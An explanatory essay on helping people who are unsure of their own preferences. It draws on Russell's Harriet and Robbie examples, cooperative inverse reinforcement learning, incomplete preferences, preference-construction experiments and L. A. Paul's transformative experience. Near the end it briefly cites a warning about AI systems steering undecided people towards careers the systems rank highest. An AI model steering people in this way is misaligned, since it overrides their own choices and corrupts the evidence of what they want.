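# Helping someone who does not know what they like: preference uncertainty and the "Green Eggs and Ham" problem

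## The problem and the framework it comes from

A person is uncertain about her own preferences when she does not know what she would like. This happens whenever her options include something she has never had, such as a food, a career or a medical treatment. Economists and philosophers study how such a person should choose. Some computer scientists study how an assistant, usually a machine, should help her when what she says she would like may be mistaken.

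Suppose Harriet is sure she dislikes green eggs and ham, though she has never eaten any. Robbie cooks for her, cares only about her good, and has some reason to think she would enjoy the dish. He can serve it anyway, drop the idea, or suggest that she take one bite. Serving it overrides her wishes. If he drops the idea, she may miss out for the rest of her life on something she would have enjoyed, and nobody will ever find out. Taking a bite is little trouble, but suggesting it after she has said no is a small imposition, and suggesting it ten times is a larger one.

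The dish comes from Dr. Seuss's children's book *Green Eggs and Ham* (1960), in which Sam-I-am keeps urging an unnamed companion to try it. The companion repeatedly refuses, but finally takes a bite and finds that he likes it.

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell (2019) mentions green eggs and ham in a parenthesis on page 237, as part of an argument about machines that serve people. The names Harriet (the person) and Robbie (the assistant) are his. "The Green Eggs and Ham problem" is a convenient label for the difficulty, but Russell does not use it there.

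### Russell's durian

Russell's main example, on pages 235 to 238, is durian, a fruit that divides the people who eat it. He quotes one writer who put its flavour above that of every other fruit and another who likened it to sewage and stale vomit. Russell had deliberately not tried it before his book came out, so he did not know whether he would like it. He adds that many people are in the same position about future careers, life partners and what to do in retirement. To settle the durian question he would need evidence, which he could get by eating some or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love the fruit and people who hate it. The question differs from a hard position in the board game Go, where the trouble is a lack of computing power, because thinking harder would not settle it.

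This way of talking assumes there is a fact to discover, and Russell defines preference so that there is one. On page 26 he asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each detailed enough to amount to living through a possible future life. The viewer's preference is whichever life they would pick after watching both, or indifference if they would pick neither. Choices between bare labels, such as "librarian" and "coal miner", are only indirect evidence of that preference. On this definition Harriet already has a preference about green eggs and ham. Her confident refusal is a prediction of that preference, and the prediction may be wrong.

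The definition is easier to accept for tasting a fruit than for choosing a career. One bite barely changes Harriet's palate, but ten years of working in a mine may change what she cares about. Russell still extends the claim to whole lives, holding that there is an answer "based on who you are now". In a note on page 317, however, he allows that Harriet's preferences may not have formed yet.

Russell then considers people who are wrong about their own preferences. Harriet might be convinced that she will dislike durian and avoid it at all costs, then find it sublime when somebody slips a piece into her fruit salad. Russell argues that Robbie therefore cannot assume that Harriet's actions reflect accurate knowledge of her preferences. Some of her actions rest on experience, others on prejudice, fear of the unknown or a weak generalisation. A "suitably tactful" Robbie could help by alerting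 her to such cases. Russell proposes only that Robbie alert her, not that it secretly feed her durian, and he leaves open what tact would require of a machine.

Mistakes like Harriet's are likely to last, because someone who wrongly expects to dislike a dish never tries it, while someone who wrongly expects to enjoy it orders it and learns better. *Preference Discovery*, by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, presents an economic model of people who have to learn their own tastes. The model predicts that a pessimistic bias about untried goods grows with time, and that preferences can become stable without reaching the true ones. In the paper's online experiment, people did learn, with the biases the model predicts, but they made even more errors than it implies.

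### Utility, expected utility and Bayesian updating

Comparing Robbie's options requires a measure of how good each outcome is for Harriet. This measure is utility, which differs from money, as the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in the eighteenth century. Russell illustrates the difference on pages 22 and 23 with a choice between ten million dollars for certain and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble is worth one dollar more on average, yet most people would take the certain sum, because each further dollar adds less to a rich person's life than the one before. If ten million dollars has a utility of 100 for Harriet and a billion has a utility of 200, the certain sum has a utility of 100 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.01 × 200 = 2.

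That last product is an expected utility: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results (losing the gamble counts as zero here). Now give the dish some invented numbers. Liking it is worth 10 to Harriet, disliking it is worth −4, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If she puts the chance of liking it at 20 percent, the expected utility of eating it is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.2.

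So she refuses, which is rational given her beliefs, even though she may be wrong about what she would like. She should try the dish only if she thinks her chance of liking it is above two in seven, or about 29 percent.

The standard justification for choosing by expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the middle of the twentieth century, they showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, her choices can always be described as maximising expected utility, whether or not she does the calculation. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* lists six such axioms: completeness, transitivity, monotonicity, decomposability, continuity and substitutability. Transitivity, for example, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, she either prefers one or is indifferent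 between them. This is the hardest axiom for an undecided person to satisfy.

The probabilities in these sums should change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose Robbie starts from the same 20 percent as Harriet and then recalls that she loves spinach omelettes. Say that three quarters of the people who like green eggs and ham love spinach omelettes, against one quarter of the people who dislike the dish. His new estimate is

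(0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.15 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.43.

At 43 percent, the expected utility of eating the dish is +2, so eating it is now better than leaving it alone. Harriet's tastes have not changed. The recommendation reversed because of one fact about omelettes, which she knows as well as Robbie does but has not connected with the eggs on the counter.

The unknown in this calculation is Harriet's own taste, which may seem a strange thing for her to bet on. In a note on page 314, Russell describes a standard way of handling this. Being unsure whether one likes durian is formally the same as being sure that one likes likable things and unsure whether durian is one of them. This appears to move the uncertainty from the person to the fruit. Russell calls it "just a trick" and credits John Harsanyi's papers of the late 1960s with making it routine in game theory. The trick makes the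 calculation formally legitimate, but it doesn't explain how Harriet could assign the values 10 and −4 to an experience she has never had. Philosophers dispute whether she can.

### The assistance game

So far Robbie has only been estimating, but what he should do also depends on how Harriet will respond and on what both of them can learn along the way. Russell proposes (p. 173) that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. An assistance game is a mathematical version of these principles.

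*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gave the first version of the framework. Its title refers to an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act, assumes that she acts optimally, and infers what reward she is pursuing. This technique has two faults as a way to design a helper. First, theR robot may adopt the person's goal as its own. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Second, the technique ignores how a person might act differently when she knows a robot is watching. She has reason to do more than make coffee efficiently, such as showing the robot where the spare beans are.

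The game that replaces it has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, such as what is in the pan and what is on the plate;
- a set of actions for Harriet and another for Robbie;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible values for a parameter θ (theta), which stands for Harriet's preferences, and a reward function that turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number;
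- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from that distribution. Only Harriet sees θ, but both players know the distribution. In each round, both see the current state and choose their actions, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the players share the reward, Harriet benefits from teaching and Robbie from learning, even though neither is specified as a separate goal.

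Russell illustrates the teaching on pages 194 to 196 with a small example from the paper. Harriet cares about paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ dollars, and at first Robbie knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. Harriet moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees what she made, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

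Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to Harriet. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But if Robbie is watching, he would take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total of 92 × $0.52 = $47.84. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, and the total is $51.00. So she gives up four cents on her own work to send him a better signal. In the solution, she makes one of each whenever θ, the value of a paperclip to her in dollars, is between 0.446 and 0.554. The upper limit is where 92θ = 51. Robbie never learns θ exactly, but he does as well for her as he would if he knew it.

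### What changes when Harriet does not know

Harriet can send that signal because she knows that a paperclip is worth 52 cents to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game so that θ is fixed and only the human observes it. Russell relies on the same knowledge in the off-switch game, a small model of why a machine would let a person stop it. He writes that Harriet knows what she wants, "or so we assume, in this simple case" (p. 197). The assumption fails if Harriet has never tasted green eggs and ham, because she doesn't know whether she likes them.

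The problem enters the mathematics through the inputs to Harriet's strategy. In the original game, a strategy is a rule for choosing the next action. Robbie's rule takes in the history of states and actions, and Harriet's also takes in θ, which represents her tastes. If Harriet does not know her own tastes, she cannot use θ and has only a belief about it. She also needs to take in how the food tastes when she eats it, which the original game does not include as an input.

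Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game has an optimal pair of strategies in which, apart from what Harriet already knows, the players need to track only the current state and Robbie's belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information in general. The proof assumes that the only private information is θ, which Harriet observes once at the start. When Harriet gathers private impressions one bite at a time, the proof no longer applies, and Robbie may have to track what she believes about herself as well as what he believes about her.

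Robbie also has to interpret her behaviour differently. In Russell's example of Bayesian inference, on page 192, Harriet accepts a window seat on a flight without checking whether an aisle seat is free, and Robbie concludes that she probably has no strong wish for the aisle. That is a fair inference about someone who has flown often. Likewise, if Harriet has eaten green eggs and ham before, her refusal is much more probable if she dislikes them than if she likes them, so Robbie's estimate of her taste should change a lot. If she has never eaten them and would refuse because of their colour whether or not she would like the taste, the two probabilities are equal and his estimate should not change at all. He therefore has to judge how much experience her refusal is based on before he can infer her taste from it.

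Russell had already accepted that behaviour can mislead us about preferences. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played moves that guaranteed his defeat by the program AlphaGo, he wanted to win but could not see how. Harriet's problem is different, because she can get green eggs and ham by nodding but does not know whether she wants them.

On page 237 Russell says that people's uncertainty about their own preferences causes no particular problems for his approach. He points to early algorithms that allow for it, including the assistive multi-armed bandit, which models helping a person who is still learning what she likes. He is right that one can write down such a model, but his optimism is harder to share given his third principle, that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. A person who has never tried a dish supplies very little information about whether she would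 like it, however long Robbie watches her refuse. Better inference from the same refusals will not supply the missing information, which has to come from her trying the dish or from some other kind of evidence about her.

Robbie and Harriet can therefore both be uncertain about the same θ, Harriet's preferences. Robbie reduces his uncertainty by observing her behaviour, and Harriet reduces hers by observing her own reactions to what she experiences. Either uncertainty can change without the other. If Harriet has eaten durian for years, she knows exactly what she thinks of it, but if Robbie joined the household yesterday, he has no idea, which is the situation the original game describes.

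In Russell's own example, by contrast, Robbie might detect that Harriet has a strong genetic predisposition to despise the flavour of durian. He would then have very little doubt about her taste, while she remained "completely in the dark". The example is hypothetical, and Russell cites no evidence that anyone can predict from a genome whether someone will like durian, but Robbie could be in much the same position if he had records of thousands of similar eaters.

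In that example, Robbie can easily use what he knows. He can warn Harriet if she is curious about durian, and agree with her if she refuses it. Suppose instead that her genes predict she would love durian, but she refuses it. In the original game, Robbie has reason to go along with her choices because she knows θ and he does not. Here he knows more about her taste than she does, so that reason no longer applies. If he should still respect her refusal, it must be because he might have misjudged her or because she has a right to decide what she eats.

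## Different ways of being unsure what one wants

How much weight Robbie should give Harriet's refusal depends on why she refuses. She might say "no thanks" or "I don't know" in any of six conditions, which can be hard for Robbie to tell apart.

| Condition | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An untried taste | Harriet has never eaten green eggs and ham | A trial, meaning a small, reversible experience of the dish |
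| Consequences she cannot compute | She compares two positions on a Go board | More thought, or a stronger player's help |
| An underdescribed option | Someone asks whether she would rather be a "librarian" or a "coal miner" | More detail about the jobs |
| Indifference | Robbie holds up two identical cartons of eggs | A coin toss |
| Incomplete preferences | She can look after her elderly mother or join a cause abroad | Perhaps nothing |
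| Confident error | She is sure she would hate the dish, but would love it | A trial, if she will take one |

Russell's contrast between durian and Go separates two of these conditions, but real choices often combine several. In his career example, a counsellor offers Alice, who is about to leave school, a choice between librarian and coal miner. She says she is uncertain. She doesn't know whether she would mind coal dust more than book dust, she hasn't worked out how to make the best of either career, and she isn't sure the local mine will stay open. She could learn something about the dust from a week underground, but very little about the mine's finances. If she tells Robbie only that she is uncertain, he cannot know which kind of help to give, so he may have to ask what she is uncertain about.

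Confident error is different because Harriet has already made up her mind. She says no at once, so Robbie will miss her mistake if he looks for it only when she hesitates. The remedy is to taste the dish, as with an untried taste, but Harriet has less reason to agree than someone who sees a 20 percent chance of liking it, because she puts her own chance at zero.

Indifference and incomplete preferences are the hardest pair to tell apart, because in both cases Harriet ranks neither option above the other. When she is indifferent, as with the cartons of eggs, she can toss a coin and lose nothing. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates incomplete preferences with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his mother. He has good estimates of how much he would contribute to the war and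 how miserable his mother would be without him, but he still finds neither option better. It would be strange to tell him that the options are therefore equal and that he may as well toss a coin.

Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, but the word has other senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes one in which a value "trumps" another, so that any amount of the first outweighs any amount of the second. Choosing between options related in that way is easy, so "incomplete preferences" is the safer term for the student's condition.

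### The small-improvement argument

A small bonus can show whether two options are equally good. Suppose Harriet has spent a year working in a library and a year working in a coal mine, so she knows both jobs. Both employers now offer her a permanent post, and she cannot put either first. Then the library raises its offer by $500 a year, and she is still unable to choose. The argument has five premises:

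1. Harriet does not prefer the library job to the mining job.
2. She does not prefer the mining job to the library job.
3. She prefers the library job with the extra $500 to the library job without it.
4. She does not prefer the library job with the extra $500 to the mining job.
5. If the two original jobs were equally good for her, she would prefer anything better than one of them to the other.

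If the original jobs were equally good, she would prefer the improved library job to the mining job (premises 3 and 5). She does not (premise 4), so the jobs are not equally good. Neither is better than the other (premises 1 and 2). The philosopher Boot concludes that none of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between the options. Premise 4 fails for the two cartons of eggs, because a ten-cent discount on one carton would be enough to decide the choice.

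A $50,000 raise might well settle the choice between the jobs too. That does not weaken the argument, which requires only one improvement that Harriet values but that does not settle the choice.

If the argument works, Harriet violates the completeness axiom, because she neither prefers one of the jobs nor is indifferent between them. A single utility function then cannot represent her preferences exactly, because any numbers Robbie gave the two jobs would imply either a preference or indifference.

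The usual argument that Harriet is irrational is that someone could exploit her with a money pump, a series of swaps that she is willing to make but that leaves her with less money. Suppose she holds the offer of the library job with the extra $500 a year. She is willing to swap it for the mining job, since she prefers neither. She is also willing to swap the mining job for the library job without the extra $500. After these two swaps, she has the offer she started with, minus $500 a year.

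In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reply with a rule from recent work that one should never accept an option less preferred than one already turned down. After giving up the library job with the bonus, Harriet refuses the same job without it, which stops the money pump. They conclude that rationality does not require complete preferences. The reply seems right, but it has a practical drawback, because Harriet (or Robbie on her behalf) has to remember what she has turned down.

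### Incomplete or merely uncertain?

Premises 1, 2 and 4 depend on Harriet's own report, but one of the jobs may really be better for her even though she cannot tell which. For example, suppose she knows that the library job has a utility of 60. The mining job is equally likely to have a utility of 40 or 80, because a year underground did not show her how she would feel after twenty years. The bonus raises the library job's utility to 61, but it still has only an even chance of being the better job. On this reading, Harriet's preferences are complete, but she still cannot say which job is better because she does not know what those preferences are.

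This explains what Harriet says better than what she does. The mining job has an expected utility of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60. If she chooses by expected utility, she should be indifferent between the jobs before the bonus and take the library job after it. If she still cannot choose when the library job's utility rises to 61 and then 62, this simple uncertainty is not enough to explain her behaviour. She might not have exact probabilities for how the mining job would turn out. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, imprecise probabilities themselves produce incomplete preferences over uncertain outcomes.

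Another response to the small-improvement argument appeals to vagueness. Just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, it may be neither true nor false that the mining job is better than the library job. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way. The philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses the argument, accepts that it does not by itself rule out vagueness, and she argues against vagueness on separate grounds.

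According to Wang, most philosophers in the field think that a choice like the student's is hard in itself, and only a minority attribute all the difficulty to ignorance. Wang asks us to imagine that the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Intuitively, the choice would still be hard. The minority can answer that the student would still not know how much each consequence matters. This answer remains possible, but the example makes it less natural, because nobody can say what the student has left to discover.

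A hidden ranking is even harder to believe in when the chooser knows the options well. If Harriet has eaten pancakes and porridge all her life and prefers neither this morning, it would be odd to insist that she really prefers the pancakes and hasn't noticed. She doesn't know green eggs and ham that well, so ignorance is the obvious explanation there, and Robbie should deal with it first. If she has tried both options, knows the details and has had time to think, and adding a small bonus to one still doesn't make her prefer it, incomplete preferences become the more likely explanation.

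### Options that are on a par

If the argument succeeds, Harriet's two jobs are either related in some way other than better, worse or equally good, or cannot be compared at all. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". Options on a par can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects and their overall value is similar.

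Chang argues by small steps that such options are comparable. In Harriet's case, the argument starts with a library job so badly paid, under so cruel a manager, that it is plainly worse than the mining job. Small improvements, each in one respect, then turn it into the job the library actually offered. If one such change can never make a comparable pair incomparable, the job the library offered is comparable with the mining job too. Boot rejects the principle about small changes and sides with Joseph Raz, who held that such options are incomparable. There is reason to doubt the principle, since removing grains one at a time does eventually turn a heap into something else.

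The dispute affects what Harriet should do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that a person may choose at random when her options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate. When they are on a par, that relation never justifies a coin toss, though an outside reason such as saving time might. Chang compares someone choosing under uncertainty to someone facing two black boxes. The comparison fits Harriet only if she has no way to look inside. If she can taste the food, tossing a coin is a poor substitute for doing so.

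Wang is more willing to leave choices to chance, and thinks a coin toss is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if the two are incommensurable. He agrees with Chang that people can often resolve hard choices by deliberating, without learning anything new. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) connects this ability with commitment. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) applies the idea to a child's medical treatment, where relief of suffering, support for life, the parents' rights and trust in medical expertise may all count. When the other reasons do not settle the choice, the people deciding commit themselves to caring about some of these values more than others. If that is right, Robbie cannot find out which job Harriet prefers by observing her more closely, because she has no preference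 between them until she makes the commitment.

Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices so that a person can take part when one arises. She thinks current designs leave no room for this. They can represent uncertainty, incompleteness and indeterminacy, but she regards parity as distinct from all three. Wang thinks her question is important but faults her for not saying which kind of AI she means or making clear what goes wrong if a machine cannot recognise a hard choice.

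Wang attributes the obstacle more specifically to how systems handle several objectives. Many combine them into one score. Robbie might score dinners by adding up weighted points for flavour, health and price. Two dinners' totals can only differ or tie, so they can never show that the dinners are on a par. Other systems list every option that no alternative beats on all counts, which is known as Pareto optimisation. This list doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. A delicious, expensive dinner and a bland, cheap one can both appear on it whether Harriet finds the choice hard, is indifferent, or would readily pay for the delicious one. Wang treats large language models separately, since they can at least describe a choice as hard. For systems that only optimise, somebody has to supply the information that Harriet has no ranking.

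### Does Harriet already have a preference about durian?

Russell thinks there is an empirical fact about whether he will like durian. Many decision researchers, including Paul Slovic, doubt that such facts exist in general. In their view, people often construct a preference when someone asks what they want, rather than looking up a stored answer, and how the question is asked influences the result.

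In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested this by playing a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them students. They then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would do so for 50 cents. A third group got no such question. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. In each round, a computer drew a random price, and participants whose minimum was below it heard the sound and received that price. Under this rule, participants did best by naming their true minimum.

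People who had first considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, and people who had first considered 10 cents asked for 39.8. The gap did not close over the nine rounds. But average prices rose consistently with duration, from 28 cents for ten seconds to 49 for thirty and 66 for a minute. The title describes this pattern, in which the starting point was arbitrary and later answers were coherent with it. The groups were small and came from one university, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than the pattern.

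In the noise experiment, participants had already heard the sound, many of them several times, but a price that someone else had mentioned still influenced how much they asked for. This is evidence against the view that tasting always reveals a preference. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) says most researchers take the middle position that people construct their preferences when they are new to a kind of product. In the noise experiment, nine rounds of experience were not enough to remove the arbitrary part of participants' preferences.

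Another of the experiments fits Russell's view better. Ariely and colleagues asked 90 students to use digits from their own social security numbers as the first price. Students with high numbers again demanded more to hear the noise, $5.76 on average against $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other nuisances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the digits made no detectable difference. The students' sense of how annoying the noise was looks stable, and only the price they put on it varied with the digits. Similarly, in a study of ordinary purchases, more than 95 percent of students valued a cordless keyboard more than a trackball, though the prices they offered varied greatly with their social security numbers.

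Arbitrary prices may be a problem for Russell's definition of preference as a ranking, because prices imply rankings. Someone who will accept no less than 50 cents to hear the noise ranks the noise plus 49 cents below silence. The experiments suggest that comparisons between similar things are fairly steady, but comparisons between very different things, such as noise and money, are not.

The small-improvement argument applies to just these cases. Ariely and colleagues suppose that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices for a bottle of wine, say from $5 to $30. She will refuse to pay $40 and gladly pay $3. At $20 her values do not settle whether she buys, and taking a dollar off would not settle it either. Something else determines her choice, and she keeps her later choices consistent with it. To an observer, she would seem to have had a definite price all along.

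Even whether people want something or want to avoid it can depend on the question they are asked. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) describes an experiment in which Ariely read his students a minute of Walt Whitman and announced a 15-minute recital. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit considered whether they would attend if they were paid that many dollars. The others considered whether they would pay that amount to attend. All the students could see both questions and knew that the digit decided which one they answered. They were then asked whether they would attend for free. Of those who had considered being paid, 9 percent said yes, compared with 49 percent of those who had considered paying.

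This comes closer to the durian question, because it concerns whether an experience is worth having at all. Still, the study measured willingness to attend, not enjoyment. A student who expected to be bored might have been delighted, which is the sort of mistake Russell describes. Ariely and colleagues also say that they deliberately chose a somewhat ambiguous experience, and that some experiences are clearly good or bad. Durian, which people tend to love or hate, may be one of these.

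How someone feels during an experience can differ from whether they would choose it again. Russell recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (pp. 238–239) in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds, and at another time did the same with a further 30 seconds at 15 degrees. The longer version contained all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more, yet the great majority chose to repeat it. Kahneman attributes this to memory giving most weight to the worst moment and the end. Russell replies that people don't have to prefer the smaller sum of discomfort. That is fair, but it means Robbie needs to know whether "whether Harriet will like it" refers to how the meal feels while she eats it or to whether she would choose it again.

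Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people derive preferences from reasons and values, so preferences shouldn't be treated as basic. They propose a three-stage model in which a person evaluates her options separately under each value that matters to her, combines those evaluations where she can, and then decides. Her preferences may have gaps where she can't combine the evaluations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences.

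The model also explains why a ranking alone is a poor guide to new cases. Suppose Harriet refuses green eggs and ham. If the colour puts her off, she might enjoy the dish with her eyes shut. If she keeps kosher, the flavour of the ham doesn't matter, and offering her a bite to find out whether she likes it would misunderstand her refusal. She ranks the options the same way in both cases, so Robbie can help only if he also knows her reason.

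Russell's position is strongest for foods and other brief experiences that produce a definite reaction, and for choices between things of the same kind. Harriet is very probably already disposed to like or dislike durian, and a bite would reveal which. His position is weaker when the experience is mild and mixed, or when she has to weigh it against money. It is weakest for careers, emigration and other choices that trade very different values against each other over many years and may change the person who makes them. Russell allows that experience can make a weakly held preference more definite (pp. 241–242), which brings him closer to the opposing view.

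A well-meaning career adviser who assumes that a client has a hidden preference may therefore do harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of AI systems that steer people who have not yet formed a preference towards the careers the systems rank highest. If Harriet then says she is happy in the library, her answer will not show that she preferred it before Robbie began to recommend it.

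## Whether one can choose rationally before trying

The earlier calculation assigned a value of 10 to liking green eggs and ham and −4 to disliking them, although Harriet had never eaten them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences nobody can assign such values in advance. If she is right, a person facing one of these experiences cannot choose the way decision theory recommends. Paul's fullest statement of the argument is her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which also uses durian as an example.

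### Paul's argument

Paul starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour but has never seen it. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson meant the story to bear on whether everything is physical, but Paul draws a more modest lesson, that in practice some knowledge of what an experience is like comes only from having it. She calls an experience that gives someone such knowledge "epistemically transformative".

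Paul (2014), in a talk called *The Transformative Experience*, gives the example of a traveller choosing breakfast in Thailand. She can order ripe pineapple, which she has eaten and likes, or ripe durian, which she has never tried. People have told her that eating durian is like eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, but she still does not know how it tastes. Normally she would imagine eating each dish and notice which she would rather have, but she cannot do this for durian. Paul concludes that the utility of eating durian is, in a certain sense, "not defined" for her, so she cannot pick the fruit whose taste she prefers.

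The argument has four steps:

1. To choose by expected utility, a person needs at least an approximate value for each possible outcome.
2. If she is choosing by what an experience will be like for her, its value depends on what it is like.
3. She cannot know what an epistemically transformative experience is like until she has had it.
4. So she cannot know its value beforehand, and any number she assigns has no evidence behind it.

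Decision theorists usually deal with uncertainty about what will happen. Someone who bets on a coin knows what winning is worth to her but not whether she will win. The traveller can be certain that the waiter will bring durian if she orders it, but she still does not know what eating it would be worth to her.

Some decision rules don't require probabilities. A cautious diner can pick the dish whose worst outcome is least bad, and a bold diner can pick the dish whose best outcome is best. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, accepts that these rules work for an odd seafood dish in an ordinary restaurant, because the diner has eaten good and bad seafood before. But both rules still need a value for each outcome, so they fail for a diner who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian spread, and can't assign those values.

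Elizabeth Harman suggested to Paul that the outcomes could be "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". Paul answers that these labels leave out how intense the delight or disgust would be, which a person can only know from experience. The same answer applies to Harriet's numbers. Even if Harriet knew that she would enjoy green eggs and ham, on Paul's view she would have no grounds for valuing the enjoyment at 10 rather than 3, and even a correct guess would not be a rational estimate.

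Paul thinks it is fine to order the durian for the heck of it when so little is at stake. She worries about choices that may also change a person's core preferences, such as whether a deaf adult should get a cochlear implant or whether to have a first child. Even then, she says that people can rationally choose to have children, so long as they do not base the choice on what they imagine parenthood will be like for them. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), stands by his 2013 view that people can rationally decide whether to try for a child, and Paul need not disagree with that view as stated.

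It is harder to say how unfamiliar an experience must be before Paul's argument applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes work by Zimmerman and Ullman on how people judge unfamiliar things. Someone seeing a yellow grape for the first time can reason from green and red ones, and someone who has never seen a grape can reason from other fruit. In the discussion after Paul's talk, the psychologist Molly Crockett cited a brain-imaging study of novel foods, such as a raspberry and avocado milkshake, in which people seemed to combine what they knew of the ingredients. Paul responds to such cases by saying that an experience is not transformative for someone who can predict it well enough.

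Green eggs and ham hardly qualifies by that standard. Harriet has eaten eggs, and if she has also eaten ham, only the combination and the colour are new. Durian is a better example, though Paul notes that someone who had inhaled a lot of sewer fumes might have some insight into it.

### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's alternative is to make the choice about whether you want to discover who you will become. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of the book, she imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have taken it and recommend it warmly, but they cannot explain to a human what it is like. In real choices with this structure, Paul puts the value on finding out. Bykvist (2015) explains in his review, *Transformative Experience*, that this value holds whether the experience turns out good or bad.

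At breakfast, then, the traveller asks whether finding out what durian is like matters more to her than a breakfast she knows she will enjoy, rather than whether durian tastes better than pineapple. She has tried new foods before and knows how much she cares about such discoveries, so she can answer this question. The rest of the decision theory is unchanged.

Curiosity is a good enough reason to eat a piece of fruit. It is less helpful to someone who must choose between Vegemite and Marmite and has tried neither, since either would teach her something new. For larger choices, curiosity alone is not enough. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on Paul's proposal, objects that a person who decides by discovery alone ignores her practical identity and any moral reasons that bear on the choice. For example, a couple who had a child purely to find out what parenthood is like would be failing to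 consider the child.

### Pettigrew's reply

Richard Pettigrew thinks the original method can still work. In *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015), he considers a bet on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, he wins a piece of toast with Vegemite, which he has never eaten, and if it lands tails, he loses £1. He knows what losing a pound and declining the bet are worth to him, but not what the toast is worth.

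His solution is to describe the possible states of the world in more detail. "Heads" becomes several states, such as "heads, and I value Vegemite toast at 10" and "heads, and I value it at −6". Each state specifies the value of the toast, so the only uncertainty is about which state is actual, and probabilities can represent that. Russell describes the same method in his note on durian and credits Harsanyi.

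Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, works through an example about adopting a child. He supposes that being a parent is worth −12 to 30 percent of parents, 3 to 60 percent and 10 to the remaining 10 percent. Someone with no other information could adopt these shares as her own probabilities. If she is sure that her application would succeed, applying has an expected utility of

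0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If staying childless is worth 0 to the applicant, she should not apply. The figures are invented, but Paul has not shown that any of the information the calculation requires is unavailable to her. She needs to know only how likely she is to value parenthood at each level, not what it is like, and other people's reports are evidence about that likelihood.

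In her talk, Paul grants that one could list every possible utility, but says that the decision then involves massive uncertainty and "becomes horrible in a different sense". This fairly describes the decision for someone with no evidence, but someone deciding whether to try durian has a great deal of evidence, including how other people react to it and how she has reacted to strong cheese.

Another of Paul's remarks helps Pettigrew more. In the 2015 paper, she says that a perfect duplicate of you who had a child probably could not convey to you what having a child is like, but that if the duplicate told you what values to assign, you could use decision theory. So a person can learn the value of an experience without learning what it is like, which removes the support for step 4 of Paul's argument. Paul sets the duplicate aside because it is science fiction, but real people resemble one another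 to varying degrees. The question is then how much you can learn from people who are only somewhat like you.

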